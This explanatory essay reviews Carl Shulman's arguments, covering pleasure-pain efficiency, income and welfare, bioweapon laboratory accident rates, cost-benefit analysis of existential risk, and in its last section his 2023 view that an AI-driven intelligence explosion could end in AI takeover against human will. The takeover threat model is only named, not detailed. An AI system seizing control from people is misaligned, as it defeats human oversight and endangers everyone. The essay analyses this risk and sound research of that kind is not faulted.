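# Carl Shulman's arguments from the blog Reflective Disequilibrium to his podcast interviews on AGI

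## The blog and its main arguments, 2012 to 2020

Carl Shulman is a researcher who writes about catastrophic risk and the consequences of advanced AI. Between 2012 and 2020 he kept a blog, *Reflective Disequilibrium*, of short, mostly quantitative essays. He gave long podcast interviews in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and in the later ones he talked mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, in early 2012 he was Director of Careers Research at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. He has also written papers with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risks. Much of his influence seems to have been private. The introduction to a 2024 interview,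 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, credits him with shaping, behind the scenes, how leaders in AGI picture the world they are creating.

The timeline lists fifty posts on the blog from March 2012 to October 2020, including seventeen from 2014 and none from 2017. Their subjects include nuclear winter, immigration, charity evaluation, farmed animals, population ethics and solar power in space. None of the titles mentions AI, but a post can involve AI without naming it in the title, as one of the two from 15 October 2020 does. Shulman published much of his writing on AI elsewhere. In 2008 he contributed guest posts to an online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, according to the foreword to Hanson and Yudkowsky's book of the debate. Papers followed on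 arms control and AI (2009) and on the difficulty of building AI (2012).

### Pleasure and pain per joule

The earliest post on the list, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, appeared on 24 March 2012. Shulman imagines computers that run simulated nervous systems on far less energy than brains need, and asks how much pleasure or suffering each unit of energy could produce on hardware built only for that purpose. He called the hardware for pleasure hedonium and the hardware for suffering dolorium. The EA Forum wiki entry *Hedonium* credits him with coining the first word, which Bostrom adopted in *Superintelligence* (2014). By default, Shulman expects "by symmetry" that the best pleasure hardware would yield as many hedons (units of pleasure) per joule as the best pain hardware would yield dolors (units of pain).

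Shulman seems to reason that we know of nothing in computation that favours pain over pleasure, or the reverse. One objection is that animals seem capable of agony that none of their pleasures can match. Shulman replies that evolution explains this imbalance. Feelings steer animals towards reproducing, and a single event can reduce an animal's expected offspring by far more than any single event can increase them, since a deadly injury rules out all future matings. Natural selection would therefore tend to make injury more painful than sex is pleasurable. On this view, the imbalance reflects the hazards our ancestors faced and is little evidence of what a designer could build. Shulman sees no obstacle to pleasures intense enough to outweigh great pains.

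Simon Knutsson (2017) replied that it is unclear what H and D count. Suppose someone tries to find out whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient by comparing "fearons" with "pridons" per joule. The question has no answer until we know what one unit of each is. One candidate from the academic literature is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a feeling that a subject can detect. But a machine could accumulate huge numbers of these differences without suffering very badly, so we might think the count overstates its suffering.

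Knutsson also points out that efficiency differs from intensity. Hardware that maximises total pleasure might produce vast numbers of faint pleasures, so H could equal D even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure. The comparison also leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware, which might be lower for hardware that produces pain.

Of these points, the one about units weakens Shulman's argument the most. He could define the units by agents' choices, so that one hedon cancels one dolor when a well-informed agent would be indifferent between accepting both and accepting neither. He does cite agents' choices, along with the quantity of neuron-equivalents involved, as data on which the symmetry "does seem to hold". Knutsson asks how such data support the symmetry, and the post offers little explanation. Defining units by choice also brings in values, because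 a person who thinks that pain matters more will define them differently, and H = D is then no longer purely an engineering claim. Shulman recognized this difficulty and noted that some people build a moral weighting into their unit.

Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure and pain lie on a common scale. Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that they are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary. Shriver draws on neuroscience in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* to argue that they are not.

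Magnus Vinding makes a different objection in *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022), published by the Center for Reducing Suffering. He grants for the sake of argument that the best pleasure and the worst pain are equally intense, but denies that this makes them equally important. Some beings declare their suffering so bad that nothing could make up for it, and Vinding asks in what sense a total that includes them is satisfying on balance. He also makes an empirical point: if competition created an asymmetry between pain and pleasure in animals, as Shulman's explanation holds, competition among future artificial minds could do the same.

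The evolutionary half of the post holds up fairly well against this. It removes one reason to think that D must exceed H, which is that suffering seems worse than joy seems good in the animals around us. The argument that D and H are equal is weaker. Someone who doesn't know which is larger should not be confident that they are equal, because a ratio of ten to one in either direction is just as consistent with that ignorance.

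### Income as a measure of welfare

In January 2014 Shulman discussed how well income can serve as a proxy for welfare. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, which makes welfare a logarithm of income. The slope of the natural logarithm at income *y* is 1/*y*, so an extra dollar adds 100 times as much welfare for someone who lives on $500 a year (1/500) as for someone who lives on $50,000 (1/50,000).

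The factor of 100 depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose chart Shulman had used, commented under the post that economists usually estimate a faster fall than the logarithm implies. If the value is inversely proportional to income to the power of 1.5, the same dollar is worth 1,000 times as much to the poorer person.

Log income alone works for comparing transfers within a fixed population. It says nothing about saving a life or adding one, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Shulman's repair was to add a constant *s* for the welfare of a life at bare subsistence, which he put at $120 a year, and to count death or non-existence as zero:

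welfare = *s* + log₁₀(income) − log₁₀(subsistence income)

He suggested finding *s* by asking what gamble a person would take. An income just under $38,000 is 2.5 above subsistence on this scale. If you would be indifferent between a certain life at subsistence and a coin flip between death and the higher income, then *s* = ½(*s* + 2.5), so *s* is 2.5. If you would accept a five-in-six chance of death for the same income, *s* is only 0.5. On 2008 figures, the average person stood a little over 1 above subsistence, and lifting everyone to the average American income would have raised that to 2.62. Shulman observed that, for someone who wants the largest total of welfare, doubling the world's population once or twice would match that gain, with less growth needed the higher *s* is.

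Three weeks later he used the logarithm to compare a dollar of general economic growth with a dollar of cash given to the very poor. Some donors to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash by phone to very poor people, also hoped to do good through work that would make the world economy grow, and they wanted to know how the two compared. Suppose an invention adds one dollar to world output and spreads it in proportion to what people already earn. Everyone's income rises by the same percentage, and the gains in log income add up to one dollar divided by the average world income. If a GiveDirectly recipient gets the dollar instead, the gain is one dollar divided by the recipient's income. The second gain is larger by the ratio of the average world income to the recipient's income. World output per head in 2012 was $11,964, adjusted for local prices. Recipients in Kenya had a median income of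 about $365 and a mean of about $431, so the ratio is roughly 30 (33 using the median and 28 using the mean).

By this measure, a gift of $10,000 to GiveDirectly does as much immediate good as $300,000 of growth spread in proportion to income. But if a change gave every person the same number of dollars, as a universal vaccine roughly might, then by Shulman's figures it would be only three or four times less effective per dollar than the cash, because so many of the people it reached would be poor.

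Foreign aid looks less important in this light, because poor people gain more by sharing in growth directly than through the aid budgets that growth elsewhere pays for. Rich countries give on average less than 0.5% of their income in aid, so it takes over $200 of growth in a rich country to produce one extra dollar of aid. Even if that dollar reached the very poorest, it would do only as much for welfare as $30 of growth shared across the world.

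All this concerns immediate welfare. Shulman listed what he had left out, including savings and the pace of research, and wrote that he thought the long-run effects matter more. In March 2014 he compared the logarithmic relationship with field evidence. An equation from the economist Justin Wolfers implied that doubling someone's income should raise reported happiness by 0.24 standard deviations. A trial of GiveDirectly's transfers, the larger of which came to about a year's household consumption, had found increases of 0.18 standard deviations in happiness and 0.15 in life satisfaction. These results are fairly close to the prediction, but a reader pointed out that a standard deviation among Kenyan villagers need not equal one across the world. Shulman agreed that the comparison was weak evidence.

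### Accidents in weapons laboratories

The two posts of 15 October 2020 deal with global catastrophic biological risks, which are the risks of a natural or man-made disease event severe enough to threaten civilisation worldwide. In *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?*, Shulman asks what would happen if a state built pandemic bioweapons and handled them as carefully as laboratories have handled dangerous agents in the past.

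His main figure for accidental infections comes from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases' laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels. Staff there had 3 accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours per full-time year, that is 317 years of work, or about one infection per 100 years. The Soviet biological weapons programme was by far the largest known. Counting only 10,000 scientists over 20 years gives 200,000 person-years, and counting 50,000 staff of all kinds gives 1,000,000. At the American rate, the programme would have had between 2,000 and 10,000 accidental infections.

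The American record contains only three infections. A standard 95% interval around that count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the record alone is compatible with anything from about 400 to nearly 28,000 Soviet infections. Shulman therefore compares his projection with the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former official of the Soviet programme, though he warns that the book has reliability problems. Alibek describes one or two accidents a week during a period of high stress, and thinks that dozens of staff died, perhaps more than 100. Shulman also cites an older catalogue of laboratory infections, in which about 4% were fatal. At that rate, his projection implies roughly 80 to 420 deaths, which is the same order of magnitude as Alibek's estimate.

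More recent work makes the rate Shulman used look high. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2025), counted 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to infections in the community. The count confirms that escapes recur, but it can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how much laboratory work it covers, and people mostly notice the leaks that infect outsiders. Figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, quoted in The Scientist's *Dude, Where’s My SARS?*, do allow a rate to be calculated. They give 1.6 infections a year among about 10,000 workers, or one per 6,250 worker-years, which is about one-sixtieth of the rate Shulman used. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* reports three confirmed infections against 1,057 active licences,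 or about 0.3% per licence. That is close to the 0.2% per laboratory-year in another American dataset that Shulman mentions, although most of the Canadian licences cover lower-risk work. The Canadian data also show no clear improvement. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, report 67.5 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences, up from 60 the year before.

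Official counts, however, are minimums. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, collected 71 incidents from news reports, government documents and journals, and note that an earlier review of medical papers contained only three of them. Workers and institutions have strong reasons not to report incidents, especially in a secret weapons programme. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (October 2026) still used about 1% a year per full-time worker as a typical prior for a leak. That prior also comes from records of past leaks, so it does little to confirm the figure.

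Despite these accidents, no engineered pandemic has followed. Shulman went through the agents that the known programmes had studied and found that almost none could spread from person to person well enough to start one. Smallpox was the chief exception, and there was a vaccine for it. He thinks we should expect this, since humanity could not have survived many highly lethal pandemic diseases in natural circulation. Weapons programmes therefore had few to take from nature. The Soviet programme tried to make deadlier ones but failed with the biotechnology of the 1980s. No pandemic followed because the technology fell short, so a successor with better technology that was just as prone to accidents could not count on avoiding one.

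Shulman takes from the public-health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby a range of 5% to 60% for the chance that a worker infected with a new transmissible influenza would start a widespread epidemic. At one infection per 100 person-years, a programme of 200,000 person-years would then produce between 100 and 1,200 escapes. At the lower rate, from The Scientist, it would produce between 2 and 19. The conclusion therefore holds for a programme on the Soviet scale even if the accident rate is sixty times lower. It may not hold for a programme of 1,000 person-years, since the lower rate gives at most a one-in-ten chance of an escape.

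Shulman thinks such an accident is more likely than deliberate use. A pandemic weapon would ravage the country that released it, so he expects a government to use one on purpose only in "bizarre and unlikely circumstances of national suicide". He treats the rate at which states have used nuclear weapons as an upper bound on deliberate use, and that rate is less than one use per state over centuries. The Soviet programme had several accidental releases into the community in about a decade, which is at least ten times that rate. This comparison uses known releases, so it doesn't need the per-worker figure. But it does depend on the programme's size, because more staff means more accidents but doesn't make a decision to attack more likely. In a small programme, deliberate use could therefore be more likely than an accident. The comparison also covers only states, and a terrorist group might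 be willing to destroy itself.

Shulman concludes that governments should use verification to ensure that no state repeats the Soviet attempt. He also concludes that independent researchers can meanwhile improve biosafety in general, which would make even an illegal programme less likely to leak. There is room for improvement, since *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) attributes 69.3% of the 309 incidents in a survey covering 2000 to 2021 to procedural errors by staff.

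### Ending the danger

In the companion post, *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Shulman argues that technology already in sight could make civilisation safe from pandemics of any origin. Genetic sequencing can detect unknown organisms, and its price had been falling fast. He extrapolates to continuous monitoring of sewage, hospitals and airports, and eventually of the air systems of single buildings, and he thinks many nations will probably have the capacity by 2050. Early warning would then make isolation effective. In the Italian town of Vò, testing everyone found 3% infected with Covid-19, and the figure fell to 0.3% ten days later and then to zero.

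Physical barriers are the second line of defence. A laboratory at the highest containment level cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot to build, while the median home in San Francisco sold for about $1,000 per square foot, so it is conceivable that whole populations could live behind such protection. Shulman guesses that some rich countries could manage it with existing technology if they had years of warning and mobilised as they did for the Second World War, but he doubts that any would do so for a speculative threat. He adds that advanced AI and robotics could make the barriers affordable by raising wealth by orders of magnitude, and that robots could keep essential work going with no risk of infection.

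He prefers these measures because they work against any pathogen and teach an attacker little. Most biological research carries a risk of misuse, which he says reduces its expected value. In his example, a technology with a 60% chance of doing some amount of good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm has an expected value of only a fifth of that good. He concedes that even barriers have a drawback, because safer laboratories remove one deterrent to state bioweapons programs, the fear of their own accidents.

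The argument changes the estimate of how long the danger lasts. If the yearly chance of a disease that ends civilisation were fixed at 0.05%, civilisation would last 2,000 years on average, and removing the risk for one year would gain 0.05% of 2,000 years, or one year. If the risk instead later fell to almost nothing and a trillion years lay ahead, the same year of safety would gain 500 million years in expectation. Shulman takes from Ord the idea of a time of perils, a limited period of high catastrophic risk after which risk can fall to a low level for good. He also takes from Ord the point that preventing extinction is worth most if we live in such a period. Shulman adds that there may be no biological time of perils at all if sequencing and barriers arrive quickly enough.

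The costs look plausible, but deployment is the weak point. As Shulman says, a detector only helps if health authorities act on what it finds. Outbreaks can also start in countries that couldn't pay for the barriers. The trillion-year figure also depends on every other threat to civilisation receding, and the post argues this only for disease.

### Habits of argument

Shulman looks for a base rate before he looks for a mechanism, and he uses base rates to draw conclusions from what hasn't happened. If pathogens escape from large bioweapons programmes as often as he estimates, the absence of any visible engineered pandemic in recent decades is some evidence that no state has a big secret programme that has already succeeded. He also likes to ask what physics would allow. In his post on pleasure and pain, he sets aside the brains that evolution produced and asks how much of each a joule of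 energy could generate. In May 2020 he argued that sunlight falling on the Earth could eventually support extremely large economies and populations.

Two posts on animal brains best show Shulman's characteristic use of rough arithmetic. In September 2013 he multiplied populations by brain mass and found that humans had about 90% of the combined brain tissue of humans and the main farmed land animals. Cattle had about 6% and chickens, despite their numbers, under 1%. In November 2015 he examined a proposal from several people that an animal's moral weight should rise with the logarithm or the square root of its neuron count. They mostly wanted to give a cow somewhat more weight than a chicken. Shulman applied the same rules to insects, assuming 100,000 neurons for each insect and 200 million for a chicken. A chicken is then worth about 45 insects under the square-root rule and fewer than two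 under the logarithmic rule. Even if weight rises in direct proportion to neurons, a chicken is worth only 2,000 insects, and there are probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for every farmed land animal. Anyone who accepts one of these rules, and thinks there is a fair chance that insects can suffer, should therefore worry more about farming's effects on wind insects than about the farm animals, a conclusion that few of the people who proposed the rules believed.

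A reader objected that neurons are the wrong thing to count, since a huge brain grown in a laboratory and wired at random would have many neurons but no consciousness. This is a reason to doubt neuron counts as a general theory of moral worth. It is a weaker objection to the 2015 post, in which Shulman assumes only that some people already give animals moral weight by neuron count, and asks whether they can accept the implications.

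## The 2021 interview: preventing catastrophe as ordinary cost-benefit analysis

On 5 October 2021, a year after the two posts on pandemics, 80,000 Hours released a long interview with Shulman, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who prioritize such risks often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman argued that this appeal is unnecessary, because the lives of people alive today justify much more spending on reducing these risks, by the same kind of cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety.

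The argument starts with the amount US government agencies will pay to save one American life, up to $4 million depending on the agency. At that price, the lives of all Americans would be worth about $1,300 trillion. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. If he is right, reducing that risk by 1% would be worth up to $2.2 trillion to the US government, counting American lives alone. Shulman thinks intelligent spending could achieve this for far less, and 80,000 Hours' summary puts the likely ratio of benefits to costs at over 1000:1.

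The 1% is a share of the one-in-six (16.7%) risk, or about 0.17 percentage points. Cutting the risk by that much would be worth $2.2 trillion (0.17% of $1,300 trillion), compared with $13 trillion for a full percentage point. A ratio of over 1000:1 therefore implies that the first 0.17 points would cost less than about $2.2 billion.

Shulman also made rough estimates on his blog by multiplying publicly available numbers, but the argument has other sources. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made a version of it in 2004, and Shulman had recommended Posner's book to the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013). Shulman's emphasis was different then. He said that disasters humanity would recover from can be compared fairly easily with malaria bednets, while the value of preventing existential catastrophes depends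 more on how much one cares about future generations.

### Testing the premises

The price of a life is, if anything, too low. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), in which Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley developed the interview's argument. Economists call this price the value of a statistical life, meaning the sum a government will spend on small risk reductions that together are expected to save one life. If people will pay $400 each to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the value is $4 million.

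Such a figure may not scale up to a whole population. American households had a combined net worth of roughly $145 trillion in 2021, so they could not have paid $1,300 trillion for anything, even their own survival. But that total is only an intermediate step in the calculation. Divided among 330 million people, $2.2 trillion comes to about $6,700 each, to lower each person's chance of death over a century by 1 in 600. That is a bigger change in risk than economists usually study, but many people could still afford the payment over time. The objection is much stronger against a plan to remove most of the risk at once.

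Ord's one in six fits the calculation less well. It covers every existential catastrophe, including some that might leave people alive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. A calculation that puts a price on deaths should not count those outcomes as if everyone died. But the figure also omits disasters that kill billions but from which humanity recovers. Ord thinks there is about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years, but only a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. One in six could therefore be too high or too low for Shulman's purpose. Which it is depends largely on how many people an AI catastrophe would kill, because AI accounts for 10 percentage points of Ord's total.

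US agencies also discount future benefits, at 2% to 7% a year, and the $2.2 trillion includes no discount. If the benefit falls evenly across the century, a 3% rate reduces it to about $690 billion and a 7% rate to about $310 billion. Even at 7%, a programme that cost $2.2 billion would return 140 times its cost. So the conclusion holds after discounting if $2.2 billion really would buy the reduction in risk, but the published summary's only support for that is Shulman's judgement.

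### Asteroids, floods and Covid-19

Shulman's precedent is NASA's programme to track asteroids and comets, which the same kind of cost-benefit argument helped to fund although the danger is remote. 80,000 Hours quotes his estimate that an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens in about one century in a million. He adds that the loss of civilisation is "probably worth more than one year of GDP". American GDP was about $23 trillion in 2021, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing a year of it is an expected loss of only $23 million per century. Valuing the lives at $1,300 trillion raises the expected loss to $1.3 billion per century, or $13 million a year. The largest asteroids alone therefore justify a modest programme, but a bigger one must also be justified by the damage from smaller, more frequent impacts.

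Asteroids were also an unusually easy case. Shulman told GiveWell that lobbying worked because more money could expand known methods, and because bad policy doesn't make an asteroid more likely to hit us. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, on which governments already spend billions and where some policies could increase the danger. AI and biology seem closer to the nuclear case. Even with asteroids, Open Philanthropy did not expect NASA to meet the latest tracking goal set by Congress (*Asteroid detection*, 2013).

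Shulman thinks governments haven't acted on the strong case for prevention mainly because voters rarely think about infrequent disasters. Spending on flood defences rises in the years after a massive flood and then dwindles as memories fade, although the yearly chance of a flood was the same throughout. He also suspects that the average voter finds it hard to tell how large these risks are, or which responses are appropriate and which merely serve the people proposing them. Politicians therefore gain little by preparing well.

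Shulman's main example is Covid-19. According to the interview's summary, it caused more than 15 million excess deaths and cost well over $10 trillion, yet governments invested far less in vaccine factories than economists recommended. Voters' difficulty in judging performance explains this better than fading memories, since the pandemic was still going on. Shulman expects both problems to be worse for threats that nobody has experienced, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

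Shulman and Thornley also describe a collective action problem, in which anyone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. They report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and that the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 included only about $2 billion in new spending against future pandemics.

### A programme with a price

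The paper with Thornley considers a decade instead of a century and lists specific measures instead of leaving the spending unspecified. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. To estimate the risk, it combines three of Ord's figures: 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. The total is about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

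Shulman and Thornley expect their measures to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the reduction saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit came after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year would leave $646 billion, which is 1.6 times the cost.

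Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, which raises the ratio to about 8. With the Transportation Department's main figure of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the ratio is just over 20. Under a stricter standard that values a year of healthy life at $100,000, a cut of 0.1 points is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

These ratios are far below 1000:1. The cautious version of the paper's programme costs $4 trillion per percentage point, while the interview's ratio implies less than $13 billion, about 300 times less. Both could be right if the first few billion dollars have much more effect than the rest, but then 1000:1 would describe only the cheapest opportunities and would not justify a large programme.

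The size of the risk reduction remains a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a huge number of worlds representing our uncertainty about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. This illustrates what a reduction of 0.1 points means but is not evidence for it. The best guess of 0.5 points is bolder than it looks, since it would remove more than a quarter of the decade's 1.85% risk. That risk figure is also based on all of Ord's 10% estimate for AI, even though an AI takeover that left most people alive would not meet the paper's definition of a global catastrophe.

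The itemised costs total about $320 billion, of which nearly $300 billion is for defence against biological threats. AI and nuclear risk each get at most $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated danger. A favourable result for the whole package therefore doesn't show that each part is worth its cost. The benefits of cheap AI safety work could be making up for expensive pandemic work that isn't worth its cost, or the reverse.

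Shulman and Thornley have separate and better evidence for the pandemic measures. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Lowering that risk by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion the measures cost. So the measures pay for themselves if they prevent one Covid-sized pandemic in five, even if no engineered plague ever threatens civilisation.

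Much of this spending follows Shulman's posts of October 2020. He had imagined constant genetic monitoring of sewage, and the list includes a Nucleic Acid Observatory that would do this across the United States, costing $18.4 billion to establish and $10.4 billion a year to run. He had also wanted verification that no state was building pandemic weapons, and in the paper he and Thornley support giving the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention more staff and the power to investigate suspected breaches. Better laboratory safety and protective equipment appear in both the posts and the paper. The paper adds the prices and a test for whether a government should pay them. The interview also covered the history of bioweapons and whether gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more infectious or deadly, is justifiable. The accident rates in the 2020 post are directly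 relevant to that question.

### Competing with malaria charities

A measure can be good value for a government that will pay $4 million per life and still be poor value for a donor. Malaria Consortium, a charity that gives children preventive medicine in the malaria season, saves a life for about $4,500. The interview compared existential risk work with the charities that GiveWell recommends, and the result depends heavily on which cost we use. If $2.2 billion reduces the risk that everyone dies by 0.17 percentage points, it saves about 13 million lives worldwide in expectation, at less than $170 each. By the paper's cautious figures, $400 billion saves 5 million lives at $80,000 each, and its best guess is $16,000 each, which is still more than Malaria Consortium's figure.

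Using reasoning like Shulman's, the AI researcher Neel Nanda concluded that work on both AI and engineered disease is justified if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in our lifetimes and engineered disease at least 0.1%. He considers discussing future generations "an unnecessary distraction". Eli Lifland disagreed in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. He thinks it very unclear whether someone who cares only about the near term would put existential risk first, and he finds it somewhat dishonest to recruit people by suggesting that they would.

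The estimates in the discussion of Lifland's essay mostly support him. One commenter took a figure of $250 billion for cutting biological risk by 1% and applied it to Ord's 3%, which gives $104,167 per life. Lifland's own table listed a much lower cost of $125 to $1,250 per life for general work on existential risk. But another commenter pointed out that this range came from a proposal about what donors should be willing to pay, so it doesn't show what their money would achieve. In the comments on Nanda's essay, *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk*, a reader assumed that $100 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and, counting seven generations, got $1,780 per life. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now raises the cost to $12,500.

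The length of the period also matters, because a catastrophe late in a century would mainly kill people who haven't been born yet. The interview's calculation uses a century of risk and today's population, so it implicitly counts many future people. The ten-year version largely avoids this, since Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans alive today would receive about 80% of the American life-years saved.

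One commenter replied to Lifland that the first money spent is the most effective. The commenter estimated that reducing existential risk would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities as long as each percentage point of reduction cost less than $234 billion. The next point might cost only $10 billion, but the one after it might cost $100 billion or more, and later ones could be less cost-effective than the charities. The commenter concluded that moderate concern for the future is enough to put existential risk first, and agreed with Shulman that the US government should spend more on it, if only to protect its own citizens. A writer whose essay Lifland had criticised answered that ordinary people would not consult a table before trying to save everyone they love, but admitted to being moved by the thought that extinction is worse than billions of deaths. Lifland replied that the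 essay should have mentioned this.

I find no conflict between Lifland's point and Shulman's main claim.

 

Lifland asks where a donor or volunteer does the most good, while Shulman asks whether governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes. Governments can be spending far too little even if a donor who cares only about people alive today should choose malaria medicine.

### What remains for longtermism

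Strong longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Shulman discussed in the interview why this view doesn't excite him, and the paper gives a political reason for keeping it out of government policy. If the nonexistence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme hardship now for a tiny reduction in existential risk. It might pay researchers in slightly risky fields large salaries to do something else, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and it would lose the support of most citizens. The notes of Shulman's 2013 conversation with GiveWell contain a similar argument from the economist William Nordhaus, that placing a high value on future generations would demand unacceptable sacrifices from people today.

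This shows that a democracy could not sustain such a policy, but strong longtermism could still be true. People can also care about the future for more modest reasons. Many would think it especially bad for their own generation to end humanity, without wanting to give up everything to prevent it. But an agency can't work out how much to spend from that conviction, as it can from cost-benefit analysis.

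Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. They argue that the best measures against AI and pandemic risk already pass a cost-benefit test, and that each measure adopted reduces the benefit of the next. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research halves the first probability and an observatory halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but the second one adopted removes only a quarter of a point. That is still a third of the total reduction, which a strong longtermist would hardly call negligible. Returns would have to diminish more steeply than they do in this example for the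 cost-benefit policy to reduce risk by almost as much.

Some projects do little for people alive today but could matter a great deal later. The main ones are refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and then rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would have the government fund these projects based on what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. US agencies have sometimes counted what people would pay to help others, as when the Department of Justice considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

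Longtermists could try to raise that sum by persuasion. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents didn't have to spend any money to agree with a statement, so their answers are weak evidence of how much people would pay.

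Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to ask for no more than citizens are willing to pay for, in private lobbying as well as in public. Voters who suspected that longtermists would impose heavier burdens once in power would have good reason to keep them out. Present and future people would then lose the protection that everyone could have agreed on.

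## The 2023 interviews: AI that improves AI, and the risk of takeover

In the 2021 interview, Shulman relied on Toby Ord's estimates for the size of the danger from AI. He later explained where he thinks the danger comes from in almost six hours of conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released in June 2023 as two episodes, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman argued that AI might soon do much of the research that improves AI. This could start an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. He saw a substantial risk that the process would end in an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans.

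### How research could speed itself up

Shulman measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. It grows when companies spend more on chips and when chips or software improve. He cited figures from the research group Epoch that showed spending doubling about every six months, hardware efficiency every two years and software efficiency in under a year. For software he mostly used eight months. At these rates, effective compute doubles about four times a year, and half of that growth comes from spending. Spending can't grow that fast for long, so continued progress would have to come from research.

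Research gets harder as it goes on. Shulman's main data come from an economics paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which covers a period when computing per dollar rose a million-fold while the research workforce behind it grew 18-fold. Shulman compares the two growth rates, while some people conclude that progress is running out. A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold increase is just over four, so each doubling of the workforce came with four to five doublings of computing per dollar. Better chips don't create more human researchers, but if AI did the research, twice the computing power could run twice as many AI workers. One of those four to five doublings would supply the extra labour needed, and the other three or four would speed up the research.

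He expects software to lead, because a better algorithm can run immediately on every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only with new chips. He guesses that each doubling of software efficiency takes 25% to 35% more effort than the one before.

The argument depends on *r*, the number of doublings of effective compute that each doubling of cumulative research yields. In a made-up example, not from the interview, AI does all the research, its research effort grows in proportion to effective compute, and the first doubling of effective compute takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but twice as much AI is available to do it, so the doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, and they take 12, 24 and 48 months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times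 as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Shulman's guess for software puts *r* between about 2.3 and 3.1. If each doubling takes 30% more effort than the last and the first takes eight months, the next two take 5.2 and 3.4 months.

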